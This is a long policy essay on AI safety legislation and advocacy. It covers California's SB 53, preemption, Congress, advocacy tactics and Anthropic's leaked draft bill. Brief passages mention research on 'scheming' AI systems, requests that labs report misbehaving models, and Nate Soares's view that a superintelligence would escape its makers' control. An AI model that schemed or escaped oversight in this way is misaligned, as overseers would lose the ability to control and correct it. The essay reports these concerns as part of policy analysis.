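For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the maximum fine fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But the attorney general could have sought SB 1047's fines only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Otherwise, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*, the state could only ask a court to order the company to comply. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework before anyone gets hurt. But the company decides what that framework contains, so a cautious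 developer may take on more legal risk than a careless one by promising more.

The companies' positions changed too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it cautious support. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, and Meta called it "a positive step". The industry was still divided when Newsom signed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, and GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it.

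The two bills also had different origins. The outside groups that sponsored SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. SB 53 drew on a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto. One of its three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote both into his bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators also removed a clause that would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions.

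### Which differences mattered

Newsom (2024) said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their danger. He feared that the public would feel safe while smaller models did the damage. But SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this objection can't have been decisive. He may have minded a crude threshold less when it triggered only light duties.

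Weaker duties and smaller fines are the most likely reason for the change. They probably also explain much of the companies' shift, so company support shouldn't count as a separate cause of equal weight. The working group probably mattered too, because Newsom would have had to justify vetoing his own experts' recommendations. We can't tell how much without a case in which he received a weak bill that his experts had not shaped.

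Newsom also had less reason to wait for federal action. In his veto message, he had pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and said California might have to act alone if Congress didn't. By September 2025, the Trump administration had renamed the institute and changed its mission, and Newsom's office presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government.

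In Kingdon's terms, the problem had hardly changed. Newsom wrote in 2024 that California couldn't afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and none occurred in the following year. Wiener, the policy entrepreneur, addressed the same problem with a new proposal, SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and critic of SB 1047, who put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September 2025 at roughly 75%.

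Governors may sign bills that place little burden on powerful companies, and this simpler theory explains both outcomes as well as Kingdon's does. It implies that Newsom would have signed SB 53 in 2024 if the legislature had sent it to him. Under Kingdon's theory, the working group and events in Washington may have been why he signed it. Two bills are not enough evidence to choose between the theories.

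### What other states gave up

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. They dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California usually allows 15 days.

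Both states therefore kept transparency requirements and gave up the power to stop a release. New York deliberately copied California, so the two laws are not much better evidence than one would be for a general rule about what governors will sign.

In Illinois, OpenAI first backed a liability shield and then endorsed the transparency bill SB 315. The switch was probably a smaller concession than it looked, because large developers already had similar duties in California, and another state's version added less of a burden than the first.

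The auditing bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 brought California back to outside checks. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and offered developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. A related bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors register with the state. According to a California Senate analysis of the 2025 draft, the requirement applied only to audits that another state law required. SB 53 does not require audits, so a register on its own would regulate auditors whom frontier developers had no duty to hire.

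### From Bletchley to Paris

National governments were moving in the opposite direction while California worked on its law. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Biden had just signed an executive order requiring developers to give the government safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Britain and America founded AI safety institutes, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

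President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, and the American and British governments refused to sign the final statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

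Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found the same change elsewhere. In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered dangers such as self-replicating models, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". The European Commission also withdrew a proposed AI liability law.

Some of what governments set up in 2023 survived. Biden's 10^26 threshold reappeared in SB 53 and in bills in Congress, and both institutes continued to test models. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) had argued that safety advocates should have devoted more of their first policy window to institutions like these. He wrote that binding rules provoke organised opposition at once, while their benefits come later if at all. An institute, he argued, provokes less opposition and can advise the government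 when the next window opens. His prediction that opponents of SB 1047 would be more effective the next time was less accurate, since SB 53 passed, though only after Wiener had dropped much of what they disliked.

### Why governments turned away

The most obvious explanation, the change of president, clearly accounts for the revoked order but fits Europe less well. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France had proposed such rules itself about 18 months earlier. Britain's governing party also hadn't changed just before the institute was renamed. Labour had been in office since July 2024, and Leicht still listed Britain as an exception to the general retreat that December. The American election may still have had an effect there if British ministers were trying to please Washington.

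Economic hopes explain France better. Between France's first position and its second, the Paris start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder and former digital minister, warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral". He was lobbying a government that already wanted a national champion, so it is unclear how much persuasion it needed.

Rivalry with China intensified in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American investors. Biden had also competed with China, restricting its access to advanced chips, but he still agreed with President Xi Jinping to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. Competition makes caution look like a disadvantage, but governments can still cooperate on particular dangers.

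The absence of a visible disaster may explain why the early interest faded, but it can't explain the change on its own, because there was no such disaster in 2023 either. Leicht thinks some officials came away from meetings in 2023 expecting AI-designed pathogens sooner than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that models were of limited help, the advocates lost credibility.

Interest returned in 2026 while Trump was still president. He signed an order on frontier AI in June and an accord with developers in September, so a change of government can't have been the whole explanation. More capable models and the summer's break-ins are more likely reasons. The administration's views still determined what kind of measures it chose, and it kept nearly all of them voluntary.

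### An accord, a dialogue and two delays

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord with Trump. AP reports that the accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors and does not rule out regulation, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Such an agreement needs no vote in Congress, so it is quick to adopt and easy to abandon.

The same month, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Biden's officials had already held talks with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva. But the Trump administration will find it harder to argue that cooperation is impossible while it is talking to Beijing about AI incidents.

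The European Union delayed part of its AI Act. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, duties for "high-risk" systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. High-risk systems are mostly those that make decisions about people, for instance in hiring or lending. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025, so the delay is weak evidence of Europe's attitude to the risk of losing control of AI.

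In Britain, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It then won a majority large enough to pass almost anything it wanted in the House of Commons. In September 2026 the government's list of AI plans still contained no bill on frontier models. Britain has few of the obstacles that slow Congress, so the most likely explanation is that ministers did not want the law enough to publish a bill.

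### How AI becomes a party issue

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how early state AI laws won or lost support across party lines. In late 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 answered. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

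The researchers also studied debates over regulations in three states. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed that courts use software to assess defendants only if its makers could show it was free of bias. After some colleagues denied that bias was a problem, the sponsor dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The legislature approved the revised bill unanimously. Bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, also helped the bill.

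In 2021 Colorado legislators debated a bill on discrimination by insurers that used AI. Insurance associations testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition in policing and schools. The only witnesses against were a trade association and a company that sold the technology. This time several Republicans voted in favour, including some who had strongly opposed the insurance bill.

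Jacobson and her colleagues call one tactic behind such results "subsystem shopping". Backers of an AI bill can present it as a matter of policing, insurance, schools or technology, and they choose the field where the parties have the fewest existing disputes. A bill about hidden software can pass where a bill about racial bias would fail, even if both concern the same program.

They also suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a disclosure rule as a first step towards stricter rules, while Republicans accept it in the hope that no more will follow. If so, agreement will weaken when legislators go beyond requiring published safety plans and propose mandatory audits or limits on release. Support narrowed in a somewhat similar way in Illinois. Both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI assessed their video interviews,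 but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that required employers to report applicants' race.

These findings are tentative. Fewer than 2% of the legislators responded, and the researchers studied only bills that became law, so they missed any that partisanship had blocked. The evidence also ends in 2022, before any state had considered a frontier AI law.

More recent disputes don't follow party lines neatly. Kraus quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz accusing a nonprofit in 2025 of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. To some Republicans, the word "safety" evidently suggested left-wing social policy. Yet a Republican White House helped stop a Republican's safety bill in Utah. Republicans have split more openly over a federal ban on state AI laws than the two parties have over safety rules.

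### Who may write the rules

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, so that no state may demand more, or a floor, so that states may demand more but not less. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would no longer apply under a ceiling but would survive under a floor.

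Companies argue that 50 sets of state rules would be expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of this sum is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

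Supporters of state laws reply that Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years without passing national rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

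Democrat Lori Trahan's changing positions show how the bargaining has moved. In June 2026 she and Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that combined federal rules with a three-year freeze on state ones (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected. In July the pair's FRONTIER Act narrowed the freeze to three areas, and after the midterms Trahan proposed federal minimum standards instead. Obernolte has not agreed, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without him.

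A floor protects the strongest state laws but gives companies less reason to support a federal bill, since they would still face different rules in different states. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, has suggested that Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He made the proposal at a December debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), where he also opposed even a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." That division might satisfy many state legislators, but it would leave the rules on frontier models, including those in his own bill, to a Congress that hasn't passed any.

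### Sixty votes and a signature

A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a bill, such as a committee vote or the president's signature. In the Senate, opponents can also filibuster, which means keeping a debate going indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Budget bills are exempt, which is why supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws put it in one.

From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Winning over four senators is plausible for a bipartisan bill, but it would be much harder to get 11 to vote against their own president.

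Democrats don't all agree on how to regulate AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals that range from technical standards to federal charters for AI companies like those for banks. Maria Cantwell, who is expected to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, would ban superintelligence permanently. More senators might support Cantwell's plan because Sanders's makes it look moderate, or the party might spend its limited time arguing about both.

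Before the midterms, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act was "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only plausible measure was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change permit rules and protect customers from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Well over 60 senators, from both parties, were therefore willing to act on a problem that their constituents see in their electricity bills.

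Some forms of pressure avoid most veto points. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about misbehaving models and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. A request is weaker than a law, but a company that refuses may have to explain why under oath.

Legislators can also attach a rule to a bill that the president needs. In early December members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China. Legislators could do the same with safety rules. Or they could build on the framework that the White House sent Congress in March, which covers child protection, electricity prices and several other subjects. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align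 their proposals with it, but could then struggle to convince voters that the result addressed all their concerns.

The new Congress will be a fair test of Kingdon's model because observers can already measure its streams. Polls and hearings show that the problem is recognised, and several complete bills exist. The politics are only partly favourable, since the administration has opposed binding safety mandates. The model therefore predicts that a separate bill on frontier AI will fail unless Trump changes his position or enough Republicans publicly break with him. If he endorses a bill that 60 senators say they support and the bill still fails, the model leaves out something important.

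## How advocates choose tactics and allies

People who want safer AI often agree about the danger but disagree about how to campaign against it. They have to decide whether to work inside a developer or criticise it from outside, brief officials quietly or mobilise the public, ask for a halt or for modest rules, and campaign alone or with groups that have other worries about AI.

### Inside a developer or outside it

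The best argument for working inside an AI developer is that its staff can add safeguards that no law requires. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, has described a company whose leaders care little about safety but let about ten employees put in place protections that need few resources. If those ten resigned in protest, nobody would do that work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has argued that an employee who criticises her company in public may also lose her influence there.

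Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, takes the opposite view. In October 2026 he told Transformer that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies. Companies can limit what insiders tell the public. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research for unflattering implications. Researchers then avoided projects they didn't expect the reviewers to clear.

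Insiders and outsiders make each other more effective. Outsiders can publish what they like, but they usually need an insider to tell them what a company is doing. Insiders find it easier to win arguments when managers fear criticism from outside.

### Quiet briefings or public campaigns

Anton Leicht, who wants experts to settle rules for frontier AI before voters take an interest, thinks the movement's two main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In a private meeting, an official can also ask basic questions and change her mind without losing face.

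But companies also brief officials, and far more often. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety campaigners can't match the industry's money without allies, and that Congress will write its laws for whichever organised groups turn up.

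Protests about superintelligence have been small so far. A march to Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The organisers wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company paused too. This demand makes sense when companies are racing each other, but it is hard to turn into a slogan.

### A halt or modest rules

Advocates who think nobody can control a superintelligence have good reason to ask for a halt. An incident-reporting law won't solve the problem as they see it, and if they ask only for that, officials will underestimate how worried they are.

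The best argument for modest rules is that legislatures may pass them, and that they make stronger rules easier to pass later. Whether they make stronger rules easier depends on how the first law is written. SB 53 left California's legislators free to add rules on outside assessment, which they did a year later. A federal law that overrides state laws could make stronger rules harder to pass, because only Congress could then add them.

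Some campaigners hope that demands for a halt will help modest proposals by making them look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, after the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. A radical flank can also discredit the moderates.

### What happened in other movements

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines studied donations made to moderate US civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Donations from outside the movement grew sharply as militant groups became prominent, and Haines concluded that donors backed moderates because they preferred them to the militants. But riots and new civil rights laws in those years could also have prompted people to give.

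Experiments can better isolate a radical faction's effect on support for a moderate one. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two, on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants in total. People who read about a faction using radical tactics, such as property destruction, expressed more support for a moderate faction, even though the moderate faction's description stayed the same. Radical demands didn't have this effect.

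A study of real protests found something similar on a small scale. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for a week. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests.

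Studies of violence are less encouraging. Omar Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. He estimated the effect of violent protests in 1968 using rainfall, which keeps people indoors for reasons unrelated to politics. The violence probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with revolutionary aims, such as toppling a government. Armed groups fighting for the same cause didn't consistently help or harm those campaigns, but they tended to reduce participation.

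These results can all be true, because a moderate organisation may gain donors and admirers while its cause loses votes.

### PauseAI, StopAI and the attack on Sam Altman

PauseAI wants an international pause and campaigns through lawful protest and lobbying. StopAI wants a permanent ban on AI more capable than people, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. If the experiments carry over to AI, PauseAI's demand alone does little to make moderates look reasonable, and StopAI's blockades might do more. Legislators may react differently from survey participants, though. A senator who rejects Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence might find it easier to defend a vote for audits.

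People also have to be able to tell the groups apart. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to explain AI risk, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington, the public mostly responds to safety advocates with "Who are you guys?" People who have never heard of these groups may blame all of them for what one does.

That risk became serious on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord forum over about two years, and had written online about extinction risk from AI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and other safety advocates also condemned it. Many people outside the movement cheered the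 attack on social media.

Nobody seems to have measured how the attack affected support for moderate safety groups. The favourable findings from other movements concern donations and survey answers, and none is evidence that attacking someone's home would help pass a law. Safety groups had to condemn the attack in any case, because it could have killed people.

Campaigners disagree about whether public organising makes such violence more likely. Transformer argues that it gives angry people a lawful outlet, and points out that the climate movement became a global cause without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. But the suspect had spent two years in the forum of an organisation that offered such an outlet. Leaders' language may also matter. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction"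 to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

### A narrow group or a broad coalition

Sherman, who now runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, wants safety campaigners to ally with people worried about their children or about data centres. Such allies have resources that safety researchers lack. Unions can organise workers, churches and bereaved parents have moral authority, and opponents of data centres have won dozens of local votes. These allies would also make the movement more representative. Seismic found in 2025 that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety, especially in technical roles.

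A group with a narrow focus can draft more precise rules and won't trade away its main demand. Leicht fears that a movement about everything, which he calls an "omnicause", would win laws on chatbots and data centres but none on loss of control. McCoy thinks legislators will also leave out the safety community's concerns if it stays out of ordinary politics.

Allies can also make separate deals. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would have overridden state rules on frontier developers but kept state child-safety laws. A child-safety group has little reason to spend money fighting a bill that leaves the laws it supports in place. The coalition was very effective against the broad ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, because that ban threatened all its members. It may be much weaker against a bill that threatens only the laws on catastrophic risk.

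### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 campaigners faced a bill of that kind from an unexpected source. Wiblin uses it to argue that many more people, including staff, journalists and outside experts, should hold AI companies to account. He thinks criticism has achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. He argues that many employees want to do the right thing, and that companies fear staff will leave if they come to see their employer as the villain. Critics can also act faster than legislatures.

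In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework, summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It then privately showed a draft bill to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October.

The draft would have let the government stop a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to Wiblin, the commerce secretary would have to prove to a federal court in Washington that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the secretary's view, and any order would expire after 45 days. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer.

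The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and with an outline that Dario Amodei published on 30 November. The details come mainly from Hashim, Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
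|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence | Register and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models |
| Halting a model | Commerce secretary can issue an emergency order | Commerce secretary has to persuade a court | Government can block a model whose abilities outgrow its safeguards |
| State laws | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Overrides the same rules, and perhaps states' power to halt a model | Sets a minimum that states may exceed |

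The "perhaps" is there because of a drafting error. The draft listed states' power to suspend a dangerous model, apparently to remove that power, but the leaked text didn't connect that clause to the part that overrides state law.

### Objections and Anthropic's reply

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects reactions to the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that he was "viscerally angry" and that the bill would protect people less than existing law did. Alex Bores asked how anyone could have watched that summer's events and still thought a framework from June was sufficient. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered. But he thought that without licensing, evaluators would compete to sell companies the cheapest and least bothersome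 audits.

Former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who wanted less regulation, also criticized the draft. He said it would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in an 18 October post, which thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length. He defended the court's role, arguing that officials could abuse a power to halt models. He wrote that the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on regulation. He also pointed out that the draft covered models a company uses only internally.

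Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse because, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes, the government had made it suspend its most advanced models in June. Wiblin accepted that worry but thought an easy remedy was to let state attorneys general petition the same court.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. Anthropic would also reconsider the thresholds and propose rules for evaluators, and was looking at ways to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. Cimino accepted that the bar for halting a model mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power, but he offered only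 further discussion. Wiblin objected that states still wouldn't be able to halt a model themselves.

### Did the criticism work?

Criticism almost certainly produced the October promises. Cimino made them two days after the leak and organised his post around the critics' main points. Anthropic had circulated the draft for feedback, so it might have changed some of the text anyway, but probably not so quickly or publicly.

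Amodei's November outline went further, since it would let states pass stricter rules than the federal minimum. This change is harder to credit to the critics, because by then Democrats had won Congress and Lori Trahan had proposed the same kind of minimum for her own bill. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) presents the essay in the context of that change of power. A company that wanted influence in the new Congress had good reason to drop a position that the leading Democrat on the issue had just abandoned. The critics may still have helped by making the old position embarrassing.

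So far the critics have changed what Anthropic says it wants, but the outline isn't a bill, and they can't easily see what its lobbyists ask for in private meetings. They learned about the first draft only because someone leaked it.

Wiblin's explanation also suggests that criticism will work better on some companies than on others. Anthropic recruits people who care about safety, so it has a lot to lose if they become disillusioned. Google kept its Pentagon agreement despite staff protests and public resignations. A developer whose staff care little what safety advocates think has even less reason to respond. As a result, critics may concentrate on the company that responds to them and leave its less responsive rivals alone.

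### Who pays the advocates

Officials who hear from safety advocates have to decide how far to trust them. Much of the field's money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where donations do the most good. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, which disclosed this in an article on the field's insularity.

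People move easily between the labs, the nonprofits that monitor them and the government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the research group that METR grew out of, and later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had annoyed the Trump White House by hiring several former Biden officials, although its policy staff also included people who had worked for Republicans.

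Some of the money is closely tied to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the company's first large investment round in 2021. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Amodei and some of his staff already fund political groups that favour AI rules. Now that Anthropic is a public company, its staff could become some of the field's biggest donors. A nonprofit that depends on them may hesitate to campaign for a rule that would lower Anthropic's share price.

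Daniel Filan of METR has compared the situation to one in which people deeply worried about climate change founded the three biggest oil companies. He was one of 17 prominent safety experts who answered a survey about the movement's mistakes. Their main complaints were that the movement was too insular and its arguments were too theoretical.

Insularity can also lead to mistakes about AI itself. One group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" AI systems to 1970s research claiming that apes had learned language, in which enthusiastic scientists over-interpreted what they saw. The group takes the risk of scheming seriously but worries that a small, close-knit community writes most of the papers. An official who hears the same warning from five organisations may think she has five independent opinions when the organisations share a funder and read one another's drafts.

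### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. A November 2025 draft executive order on state AI laws blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as SB 53, according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*. On this view, leading labs and the advocates they fund frighten legislators into passing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

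The strongest reply is that SB 53's heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, not on start-ups. Anthropic has also supported rules that would be costly for itself. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic backed a Massachusetts proposal in September 2026 to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. But the draft bill that leaked the next month would have overridden state rules of that kind.

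The reaction to the draft is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't control the advocates. Bores attacked it even though Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, had spent heavily to support him. Transformer's criticism was among the harshest. Funding may still influence which questions researchers study and which scandals they investigate, which would be much harder to detect than silence about a leaked bill.

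### Stopping everyone or helping the careful

Behind many of these choices is a disagreement about whether any developer should be building superintelligence. People who want the more careful developers to lead argue roughly as follows:

1. Someone will probably build very powerful AI, because no government can reliably stop everyone.
2. The outcome depends partly on who builds it first.
3. A careful developer at the front can use its lead to work on safety and its prestige to win better laws.
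4. Safety-minded people should therefore help that developer stay ahead.

Amodei holds a version of this view. In his November essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states develop the technology first, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

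Opponents such as Nate Soares reject the second step because they expect a superintelligence to escape anyone's control, no matter how careful its makers are. They think a careful developer mainly adds another fast competitor and makes the race look respectable. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has proposed a ban with Sanders, wrote in response to Amodei's essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

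Hashim criticizes the third step. Anthropic had long argued that leading the field would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to push for adequate laws. When it used that influence in 2026, it offered a bill that he considered weaker than one already before Congress. Amodei's later outline partly addresses this criticism, but it came only after the company had been caught.

An advocate can, without contradiction, want a worldwide halt and prefer that a careful developer lead if the halt never comes. Acting on both views is harder. A gifted researcher who joins Anthropic strengthens the careful developer but also speeds up the race she wants governments to stop.
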